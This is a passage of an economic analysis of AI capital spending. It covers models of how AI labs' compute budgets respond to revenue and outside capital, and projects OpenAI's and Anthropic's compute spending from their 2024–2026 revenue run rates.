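| Depreciation is 15% a year | 2.2 |
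| Spending in 2027 only matches 2026 | 2.4 |
| Spending arrives in the years shown, with the companies reaching their desired capital at the end of 2027 | 3.5 |
| Half of 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued unchanged | 4.4 |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| Required return falls from 15% to 5% | 1.7 |

The required return drops out of the original calculation only if it is the same before and after the boom. Wachter and Wachter argue that, if anything, it rose. But if investors became willing to accept a lower return, companies would have built more even without better technology. In Caballero's model, overoptimism affects prices as a lower required return would. Investment data alone are not enough to distinguish a real jump in productivity from the overvaluation he describes.

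Competition causes a similar problem. When a few companies race for a market that one of them may dominate, each may build for a larger share than it will get. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factors range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so every company still seems to expect a large gain.

This test doesn't settle the matter, because a company invests for growth in its own business, whether it expects that growth to come from a larger market or from rivals' share. Suppose a market is about to double and five equal companies each expect to raise their share from 20% to 27%. Each one builds for 2.7 times its current business, and the company-by-company method gives 2.7 for all of them. But the expected shares add up to 135%, and the market will only double. A company might also invest to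 protect its existing profits, and the method would count that investment as expected growth too.

Other motives push the estimate down. Cautious managers may invest too little, and companies with market power may limit capacity to keep prices high. The companies may also be wrong about AI. *Updating our AI bubble call*, a 2026 post in the newsletter econjared, argues that AI spending and valuations have moved even further ahead of profits and investor returns since its writers first warned of a bubble.

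The motive hardly matters for predicting how many chips companies will buy this year, but it matters more for predicting what they will do after a disappointment. A company that expected AI to raise productivity would cut back if the gains didn't come, while one that feared losing its market might keep spending as long as its rivals did.

### From one boom to a forecast

A single surge in spending is at best enough to estimate the size of one boom, but not how often booms happen or whether the next would be as large. Wachter and Wachter assume that later booms are the same size, and that another has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

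| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Addition to GDP | Yearly investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

After 2030 the yearly chance of a boom drops to 4%, a figure based on share prices. S&P 500 companies pay dividends of about 1% of their market value. If investors require an 8% annual return, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% yearly chance of a boom that multiplies dividends by 2.7 produces that growth on average. But this attributes all the expected growth of 500 companies to AI booms. If ordinary growth supplied two of the seven percentage points, the chance would be 3%.

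The scenarios are therefore much less certain than the 2.7, which is itself uncertain. They are still useful for a takeoff model because they show how spending could respond to expected value. In 2028, before anyone knows whether another boom is coming, the 50% chance of one leads companies to want and build 78% more capital, $2.97 trillion instead of $1.67 trillion. A modeler could use the same formula to set a lab's compute spending, replacing the 50% with the chance that the next generation of AI will be far more valuable. Revenue would then affect spending mainly as evidence about that chance.

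By the same formula, if neither boom arrives, the companies want only $1.76 trillion of capital but own $2.97 trillion. Even if they stopped buying hardware, depreciation would take nearly two years to remove the excess. In their main projections, Wachter and Wachter instead let companies close a third of the gap each year. Yearly investment still eventually settles at $441 billion, 60% below the 2027 estimate, even though the first boom was real and nobody defaulted. Building up a stock of chips quickly costs much more per year than maintaining it, so a modeler who extrapolates from the build-up years could overestimate later spending even if AI keeps all the value it has gained.

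The two papers also disagree about the cost of capital. Caballero expects the interest rate to rise during the boom and then fall below its starting level. Wachter and Wachter find that if AI came to dominate the economy, safe interest rates would rise by about half a percentage point and the extra return that shareholders demand for risk by about three points. A takeoff could therefore make its own financing somewhat more expensive. Wachter and Wachter's investment formula keeps the required return at 15%, and raising it to 18.5% to include both increases would cut the capital that companies want by about 12%.

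## One lab under two funding rules, a worked model

The published models differ in so many ways that their funding rules are hard to compare directly, so this section follows one invented lab under different rules. The numbers below illustrate the loop between better AI, revenue and compute, and are not a forecast for any company.

### The loop and its algebra

Suppose revenue depends on effective compute as follows:

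revenue = k × (compute budget × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms)^η.

Here k is a constant, and η measures how strongly revenue responds to effective compute. If η is 0.4, doubling effective compute raises revenue by 32%. Extra compute can raise revenue by improving the models or by letting the lab serve more customers.

Let g, s, p and a be the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors of revenue, the compute budget, computation per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms. Then

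g = η(s + p + a).

If the lab always spends the same share of its revenue on compute, its budget grows as fast as its revenue, so s = g. Substituting and rearranging gives

g = η(p + a) ÷ (1 − η).

Suppose that each year chips deliver 1.3 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms become three times as efficient. Then p + a is 0.26 + 1.10, or 1.36. Revenue and the compute budget both grow about 2.5-fold a year if η is 0.4, and about 3.9-fold if η is 0.5. The share of revenue spent on compute doesn't appear in the formula, so a lab that spends 80% grows no faster than an otherwise identical lab that spends 40%, though it is always larger.

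At η = 1 the formula divides by zero, and there is no steady growth rate. It is easier to see what happens instead if each year's budget depends on the previous year's revenue. Revenue growth in one year is then

(3.9 × revenue growth in the year before)^η,

where 3.9 is the combined yearly gain from chips and algorithms. With η at 0.4, a lab that has just grown tenfold grows 4.3-fold the next year, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold, and settles at about 2.5-fold. With η at 1, a lab that has just grown 1.5-fold grows 5.9-fold the next year and 23-fold the year after. It accelerates until it runs out of chips or customers. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, growth through the training-compute loop speeds up by itself only when the product of two elasticities is above 1. Here it already does so at exactly 1, because chips and algorithms are improving as well.

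### Checking the two rates

The 1.3 for chips looks low for a lab that buys its own. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, or 45% without adjusting for inflation. At 45%, the revenue-financed lab grows 2.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. However, performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

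Those are purchase prices, and labs mostly rent. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, short-term rental prices rose more than 40% from their low in February 2026. If better chips did not lower the price the lab pays per unit of computation, its compute would grow only 2.1-fold a year.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, with a 95% range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Across that range, the revenue-financed lab's growth varies from 1.8-fold to 3.6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a similar gain, about threefold a year, from the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

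Some estimates are far higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, measured the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. That rate is more relevant to a lab copying last year's best model than to one trying to surpass it, so threefold is a more reasonable assumption for a leading lab.

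### Five years from the same start

The invented lab starts with $1 billion in annual revenue, an $800 million compute budget and $200 million in other costs, so it breaks even. Other costs stay at 20% of revenue, and η is 0.4. With a frozen budget, the lab keeps its compute spending at $800 million a year and saves any surplus. Under revenue financing, it keeps spending 80% of revenue on compute. Under capital financing, it quadruples its compute budget each year and investors cover the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

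| $ billion | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen budget: revenue | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 15 |
| Frozen budget: compute | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Revenue-financed: revenue | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 15 | 38 | 93 |
| Revenue-financed: compute | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 12 | 30 | 75 |
| Capital-financed: revenue | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 | 81 | 243 |
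| Capital-financed: compute | 0.8 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 51 | 205 | 819 |
| Capital-financed: new outside capital | 0 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 30 | 140 | 625 |

Revenue grows 1.7-fold a year with a frozen budget, entirely because of better chips and algorithms. It grows 2.5-fold under revenue financing and 3-fold under capital financing. By year five, the capital-financed lab spends 11 times as much on compute as the revenue-financed lab but earns only 2.6 times as much. The revenue-financed lab would reach that revenue about a year later, without the $800 billion from investors.

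The effect on the length of a takeoff is similar. At these rates, the capital-financed lab would cover Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in 3.4 years, the revenue-financed lab in 4.1 years and the lab with the frozen budget in 6.8 years. These times exclude any speed-up from AI doing research.

Outside capital comes with a growing gap between spending and revenue. The capital-financed lab's budget grows 4-fold each year and its revenue 3-fold, so the ratio of spending to revenue rises by a third annually. After five years it is about 4.2 times higher, having gone from 0.8 to 3.4. This follows from the algebra whatever the exact numbers. The ratio grows at the rate

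s − g = (1 − η)s − η(p + a),

which is positive whenever the budget grows faster than it would under revenue financing. As long as η is below 1, a lab can't keep using outside capital to grow faster and also keep its spending in line with its revenue.

Investors therefore have to accept a larger gap every year. They might do so if they expect η to rise as AI becomes able to do whole jobs, or the lab to slow its spending later and let revenue catch up. In the example, the total they have invested more than quadruples each year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimated that the capital OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received was growing between 2.2-fold and 3.5-fold a year, so the invented lab would eventually need more than investors were used to providing.

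### If the capital stops in year three

Suppose investors cover year three and then stop. In year four the lab can spend only what it earns, so its compute budget falls from $51 billion to $30 billion. Its revenue still rises, from $27 billion to $38 billion, because better chips and algorithms more than make up for the cut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same risk for the industry. If investment fails to produce revenue, companies may cut spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on algorithms.

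From year four on, the lab is exactly where it would have been if it had never raised money. This result is too pessimistic, because the model ties each year's revenue to that year's compute. A real lab would keep its trained models and its customers, and a lab that owned its chips could go on using them. As Epoch AI points out, even flat spending on chips can add to the total stock for years.

A lab with long rental contracts might be unable to cut its budget by 40%. Keeping the budget at $51 billion would take another $14 billion of outside capital in year four. By year five, revenue would cover the full budget. In this example, the lab could therefore survive the loss of funding if someone provided that $14 billion, but only because algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless of how little the lab spends.

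### Capital as a multiple of revenue

Investors might instead provide a fixed amount for every dollar the lab earns, which raises its revenue but not its long-run growth rate. If they add 80 cents per dollar, the compute budget doubles from 80% of revenue to 160%. Revenue ends up 59% higher than under revenue financing, which puts the lab about six months ahead, but growth returns to 2.5-fold a year.

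A lab on this rule is still vulnerable to changes in investor sentiment. If investors withdraw completely, the compute budget falls 22% that year and revenue grows only 1.6-fold. The fall would be worse if investors had based the multiple on recent growth, because slower growth would bring in less capital, which would slow growth further.

Faster growth requires a multiple that keeps rising. Suppose that each 1% increase in revenue leads to a 1.25% increase in the compute budget, because investors are willing to advance more per dollar to a larger lab. The growth formula becomes

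g = η(p + a) ÷ (1 − 1.25η).

With η at 0.4, revenue grows 3-fold a year and the compute budget 3.9-fold, almost the same as in the capital-financed example. Growth now accelerates once η reaches 0.8 instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar reading of their own model, in which better AI increases a lab's budget through revenue or fundraising. They say lab budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations, and they would like data on how labs' financing costs respond to better AI.

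### Paying before the revenue arrives

In the model so far, compute earns money in the year the lab pays for it. Actual delays vary. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives about two years for building a gigawatt data center.

If the lab has to pay for compute a year before using it, growth still settles at 2.5-fold a year, but every milestone comes later. The setback is

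delay × η ÷ (1 − η),

which is eight months for a one-year delay and 16 months for a two-year delay when η is 0.4. It is shorter than the delay itself because algorithms keep improving in the meantime.

Investors can remove this setback by covering a funding gap that stays constant relative to revenue. To buy next year's compute now, the revenue-financed lab has to spend 80% of next year's revenue, or about $1.98 for every dollar it earns this year. It has 80 cents of its own, so investors have to provide the other $1.18. This is probably the easiest kind of outside capital to justify, since the lab is only borrowing against one more year of growth at its current rate.

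If η is 1 or more, the delay determines how long each round of the loop takes, so a longer delay makes growth accelerate more slowly.

### How large η might be

Nobody has measured η well. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that fast growth in compute can continue only if revenue keeps up, and calls for more work on how revenue scales with compute. The existing evidence implies very different values of η.

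The lowest elasticities come from experiments on workers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested professionals on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. They needed 6.3% less time when the model they used had ten times as much training compute, which implies an elasticity of 0.03. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) tested translators and found that a tenfold increase in training compute raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%, which implies an elasticity of 0.06.

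These figures describe a worker's total output, while customers pay for the part that AI adds. Suppose one model raises a worker's output by 20%, and a second, with ten times the training compute, raises it by 28%. The worker produces only 7% more with the second model than with the first, but the AI's contribution is 40% larger, so an AI company that charged in proportion to that contribution would have an η of about 0.15. The experiments also leave out tasks that weaker models couldn't do and new customers.

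In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) model a monopolist that chooses the size of its language model, how much data to train it on and how much output to sell. More training lets the firm charge more, usually with diminishing returns. Hao and Merrill find that current growth in training spending makes sense only if customers' willingness to pay barely diminishes as quality improves. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how quickly optimal spending can rise, so it is more useful for identifying excessive spending than for justifying current spending. Even with a generous estimate of demand and no inference costs, revenue in their model grows only as about the 0.23 power of training compute.

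Estimates based on the labs' own growth are higher. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that leading labs' compute grows three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows nine- to twelvefold, and η is between 0.56 and 0.73.

Two published findings together imply a still higher η of almost exactly 1, the value at which growth starts to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project found that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on that index, so a gain of 0.065 points corresponds to about 1% more revenue.

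| Basis | Implied η |
|---|---|
| Experiments on workers' output | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Hao and Merrill's demand estimate | 0.23 |
| Growth in labs' revenue and compute | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Capabilities index and revenue | 1.0 |

The last two rows probably overstate η because they attribute all revenue growth to effective compute. Margins and the share of compute used for inference have also risen. Customers also take time to adopt existing models, and You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. If adoption alone raised revenue by 50% to 100% a year, the midpoints of 80,000 Hours' growth ranges would imply an η between 0.35 and 0.47. An η of 0.4 is therefore plausible, though there is little evidence for it.

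If η were just above 0.5, revenue alone could pay for a fourfold increase in compute spending every year, so a lab that raised outside capital to quadruple its budget wouldn't gain any speed. The effect of outside capital on a takeoff therefore depends heavily on η, which the evidence barely constrains.

How fast algorithms improve is also uncertain. If they improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same history of revenue and compute would imply an η of about 0.42 instead of 0.64, before any correction for adoption. A modeler who assumes faster algorithmic improvement should therefore also lower η, or the forecast will show much faster growth than the labs have had.

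### Falling prices and rival labs

Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* explains why η could in principle be well above 1. With twice as many chips, a lab can run twice as many copies of its model. It can also double the compute for training, which makes each copy more productive. Epoch AI's formula is

output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^c,

with c around 1, so doubling all compute roughly quadruples output. If prices stayed the same, revenue would quadruple too, giving an η of about 2.

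However, selling more output usually means accepting lower prices. For η to fall from 2 to 0.4, the price would have to drop by about 0.8% for every 1% increase in output. If it drops by only 0.5%, η is 1. The increasing returns also have limits, because extra training can replace inference compute only up to a point.

Competition pushes prices down further. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, faster than better algorithms alone would explain. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a lab's margin depends on how much better its model is than the next best alternative. A lab that improves quickly may therefore earn little more if its rivals improve just as quickly.

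Suppose that 1% more effective compute raises a lab's revenue by 0.4%, but 1% more at its rivals lowers it by 0.2%. If all the labs increase their effective compute by 1%, each lab's revenue rises by only 0.2%. Revenue at revenue-financed labs would then grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If all the labs instead quadrupled their compute budgets each year, their revenue would grow 1.7-fold a year, and the ratio of compute spending to revenue would more than double annually instead of rising by a third.

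Each lab still gains 0.4% when it alone increases its effective compute by 1%, so each has a reason to keep raising money. Investors who judge a lab by what it could earn if its rivals didn't add compute would collectively provide too much money.

Rivals can also make compute more expensive. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models labs that reinvest a share of their profits and suppliers that charge more as orders increase. For the invented lab, higher chip prices would reduce p and slow growth under every funding rule.

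### Algorithms that need compute

The least realistic assumption is probably that algorithms improve threefold a year even if the lab's compute budget never grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress to changes whose benefits depend on scale, especially the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer used in today's language models. A lab with little compute would gain much less from such a change.

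Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute each year. If their budgets stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they had. Past progress may therefore overstate how much future progress needs growing compute.

The table shows how much this matters, with η still at 0.4. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year when the lab's computing power grows at that rate. When computing power grows more slowly, some or all of the progress in algorithms slows in proportion, measured in logs.

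| Share of algorithmic progress that needs growing compute | Frozen budget | Revenue-financed | Capital-financed | η at which revenue-financed growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.0 |
| Half | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.75 |
| All | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.59 |

The capital-financed lab is hardly affected because its compute grows fast enough to keep algorithms improving. The revenue-financed lab falls much further behind, so outside capital makes more difference than in the basic model. The threshold for acceleration is also lower, since each dollar of revenue now pays for better algorithms as well as more compute.

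Losing outside capital in year three would also be more serious if all progress in algorithms needs growing compute. A lab that holds its budget at $51 billion would then wait nearly five years for revenue to cover its costs, instead of about a year and a half. Until then it would need about $68 billion more from investors, compared with $14 billion in the basic model.

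## Projecting compute budgets from the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Forecasters usually project real labs' revenue by extending the revenue record, instead of using a formula like the invented lab's. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the market for leading models, and You and Bye have tracked their combined revenue run rate since the start of 2024. The table also shows each company's run rate separately and adds later figures.

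| Run rate, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| July–August 2025 | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| End of March 2026 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| July–August 2026 | 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of September 2026 | 50 | 71 | 121 |
| End of October 2026 | 50 | 81 | 131 |

Three of OpenAI's figures (the start of 2025, the start of 2026 and March 2026) are the combined total minus Anthropic's share. Anthropic's figure for July 2025 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Its March figure comes from an interview with its finance chief, Krishna Rao, summarized in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, took the October figure from the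 company's share-offering documents and calculated the one for September. OpenAI's figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and then rose 3.5-fold by August 2026. Over the next three months it rose by a quarter, equivalent to 2.4-fold growth a year.

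### From revenue to a compute budget

A projection takes three steps. The forecaster picks a growth rate for revenue, assumes a ratio of compute spending to revenue, and multiplies. Since a run rate describes a moment and a budget covers a year, the forecaster also has to convert one into the other. If the run rate is R at the start of a year and grows g-fold by the end, revenue for the year is

R × (g − 1) ÷ ln g.

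Suppose the two companies end 2026 with a combined revenue run rate of $140 billion, slightly above the latest figures. The table uses three growth rates. The lowest, 1.5-fold a year, is a rate You and Bye expect at some stage if the market matures. The middle one is the pace from August to October 2026, and the highest, 4.3-fold, is the average since the start of 2024.

Anthropic has the lower ratio of compute spending to revenue. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that its compute bill was 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026. OpenAI's revenue run rate probably averages around $35 billion over the year, which makes its ratio about 140%.

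| $ billion | Revenue, 2027 | Revenue, 2028 | Compute at 58%, 2027 | Compute at 58%, 2028 | Compute at 140%, 2027 | Compute at 140%, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 173 | 259 | 100 | 150 | 242 | 363 |
| 2.4-fold a year | 224 | 537 | 130 | 312 | 313 | 752 |
| 4.3-fold a year | 317 | 1,362 | 184 | 790 | 443 | 1,907 |

The choice of ratio changes the 2027 budget 2.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for the choice of growth rate. By 2028 the growth rate matters more, and the highest budget is nearly 13 times the lowest.

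The ratio of compute spending to revenue also determines whether the labs can pay for compute from revenue alone. At 58%, revenue covers the compute bill with money left for salaries. At 140% and middling growth, the two labs would need $215 billion from investors or savings in 2028 just to pay for compute.

The bottom-right figure is hard to believe. Epoch AI puts capital expenditure on AI across the whole industry at close to $1 trillion a year. A year's rent covers only part of a chip's purchase price, so the companies renting out chips would have to own several trillion dollars' worth of equipment by 2028. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Performance per dollar is improving 49% a year, so spending on these chips has grown only about 1.7-fold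 a year. If lab budgets grow faster than this, labs must take a rising share of the industry's output or push up its prices.

The companies' own plans are closer to the top row. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, according to a report from The Information cited by 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic has commitments of about $448 billion due by the end of 2030, mostly for infrastructure, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. The two figures total roughly $1.2 trillion. Extending the 1.5-fold row to 2030 gives a four-year total of $0.8 trillion at the lower ratio and $2 trillion at the higher one. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, so the plans don't rule out faster growth.

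### The ratio moves

The weakest step is assuming a constant ratio of compute spending to revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and earned $4.5 billion in revenue, a ratio of roughly 150%. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion and earned $16.3 billion, a ratio of 55%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A forecaster who predicted that half-year's revenue exactly but kept the 2025 ratio would have expected $24 billion in compute spending.

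The ratio also jumps between quarters, from about 72% in the first quarter of 2026 to 48% in the second and 58% in the third. Even Anthropic couldn't predict it well a few months ahead. Its guidance for the second quarter was 56%, according to TensorFeed.

OpenAI's ratio of compute spending to revenue has been steadier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the company spent around $17 billion on compute. That is about 130% of revenue, close to the 140% for 2026. Projecting both companies' compute budgets from a single ratio would therefore miss the main difference between them.

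### The February 2026 forecast

Epoch AI made a forecast of this kind in time for events to test it. In February 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to each company's run rate from the point where it first reached $1 billion. OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. Two such curves cross after

ln(larger revenue ÷ smaller revenue) ÷ ln(faster growth ÷ slower growth)

years. Starting from $21 billion and $9 billion in January 2026, the formula gives a crossing in October. Epoch AI's fitted curves began the year slightly closer together and crossed in August, at about $43 billion. The 90% interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027, but it reflected only the statistical noise in the data.

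Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7-fold a year in July 2025, which would delay the date its revenue passed OpenAI's to December 2026. Both companies also expected slower growth than their trends implied, another reason to expect a later date. One reader who commented on Epoch AI's newsletter about the forecast thought Anthropic would be lucky to catch up by the end of the year. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in December 2025 that it was perhaps most likely that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026).

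Based on the companies' reported figures, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's around the middle of March 2026, at about $25 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $25 billion in February and had barely changed by the end of March, while Anthropic's grew from $9 billion to more than $30 billion during the first quarter. The forecast date for the crossing was five months too late, and the forecast revenue at that point was about 70% too high. The actual date was still within the forecast interval, near its early end.

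| Growth per year | Epoch AI's fitted trend | Company's own expectation for 2026 | Start of 2026 to latest figure, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Anthropic | 10-fold (7-fold since July 2025) | 4-fold or less | 14-fold |

Epoch AI's statistical test had given moderate support to the projection in which Anthropic's growth was slowing, but that projection was less accurate than the one without a slowdown. Anthropic's own expectation was even less accurate, so company guidance is not necessarily a safer choice because it is cautious. OpenAI's result fell between the company's expectation and the trend.

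The forecast for each company was well off, but the errors partly cancel. Extending both trends from January gives a combined run rate of about $120 billion at the end of October, compared with an actual $131 billion, so a projection of compute spending based on combined revenue would have started from a good revenue figure. However, one success over ten months isn't much evidence that the method works for 2028, and the growth was far from a smooth exponential.

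### What the revenue figures leave out

The curve is fitted to run rates, which can be much higher than actual revenue. Anthropic's recognized revenue, the amount that accounting rules let it count as earned, was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion annualized. Its run rate a month after the quarter ended was $81 billion. The difference can be much larger over a full year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was half its run rate at the end of that year.

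Because Anthropic's run rate rests mostly on 28 days of usage fees, one busy month can raise it quickly. Ehsan notes the company's warnings that holidays can distort the figure and that it may include money from customers later found to have broken its usage rules. OpenAI combines current subscriptions with a projection of the year's usage, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini, so outsiders can't be sure the two companies' figures are comparable.

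The companies' different ways of booking cloud sales cause an even bigger problem. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full (gross booking), as Anthropic does, instead of only OpenAI's own cut (net booking). AI stocks fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

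On that basis, the two companies were almost level at the end of September, at about $70 billion and $71 billion, instead of $21 billion apart. If gross booking would have added the same 40% to OpenAI's revenue throughout 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, at around $44 billion. That is almost exactly the revenue Epoch AI predicted in its February forecast, and only three months earlier than predicted. However, the 40% is a guess for the earlier months, and Epoch AI was forecasting the figures as reported.

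A compute projection can use either gross or net revenue, as long as the ratio is based on the same kind. OpenAI's ratio is 140% on net revenue but would be about 100% on gross revenue, although the amounts it pays for chips and keeps from customers would be the same. Applying Anthropic's 58% to OpenAI's net revenue, or OpenAI's 140% to Anthropic's gross revenue, mixes gross and net figures.

The records are also very short. Epoch AI had little more than a year of data on Anthropic above $1 billion. The fit was excellent, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but almost any fast-growing series fits an exponential well over so short a period. Growth since then depends heavily on which months one uses:

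| Anthropic in 2026 | Run rate, $ billion | Growth over the period | If it continued for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 9 to 30 | 3.3-fold | about 120-fold |
| April–July | 30 to 65 | 2.2-fold | 10-fold |
| August–September | 65 to 71 | 9% | 1.7-fold |
| October | 71 to 81 | 14% | 4.9-fold |

Some of this variation may arise because the $65 billion figure came from a press report and the next two came from the company's filing. If the true figure at the end of July was $60 billion, annualized growth over August and September would be 2.7-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

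### Did revenue lead spending or follow it

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026) that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that. In the third quarter it was 12 times as high as a year earlier, which explains why compute spending is a far smaller share of revenue than it was in 2025. In the most recent quarter, however, compute spending grew faster than revenue, rising nearly 80% from the quarter before while revenue rose 47%.

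OpenAI's revenue and compute have grown together. Its data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue run rate was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt on all three dates. Growth rates alone can't show whether revenue pays for compute, compute makes revenue possible, or OpenAI plans both together.

Anthropic made large compute commitments before the revenue arrived. In November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year by Epoch AI's account, it committed at least $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud and announced a $50 billion data-center project with Fluidstack. Demand for its agents, Claude Code and Cowork, then grew faster than it had planned. By April it was limiting use during peak weekday hours, as Tech Brew (2026) reported, and Amodei was arguing that losing some customers for a while was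 better than going bankrupt by overestimating demand.

The purchases that followed look like a response to revenue. In December 2025, Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion over roughly a decade, which 龙 attributes to the surge in demand. The two figures cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but the plan clearly grew. In the third quarter, Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion in compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. If it had foreseen the demand, it probably would have avoided much of that extra cost.

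Anthropic's compute contracts outpaced its revenue in late 2025. Its revenue then outpaced its compute capacity, and its spending has been catching up since. OpenAI fits the capital-financed pattern better, since its compute budget exceeds its revenue and it recently raised its forecast of compute spending by 2030 from $665 billion to $750 billion.

Like the hypothetical lab with long rental contracts, Anthropic might be unable to cut its spending quickly. Much of its revenue depends on usage that customers haven't committed to, while its compute contracts run for years. If revenue fell, a projection that multiplies it by the previous year's ratio of compute spending to revenue would predict a cut that the contracts may not allow. Linking each year's spending to the revenue the lab expected when it signed the contracts would be more realistic.

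### Waves of adoption or a market as large as the economy

Whether revenue can keep growing near its past rate is disputed, and You and Bye describe two views. The first is that past growth came from a series of adoption waves, each of which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised it to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. The coding agents that took off around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 started another wave, which may also level off.

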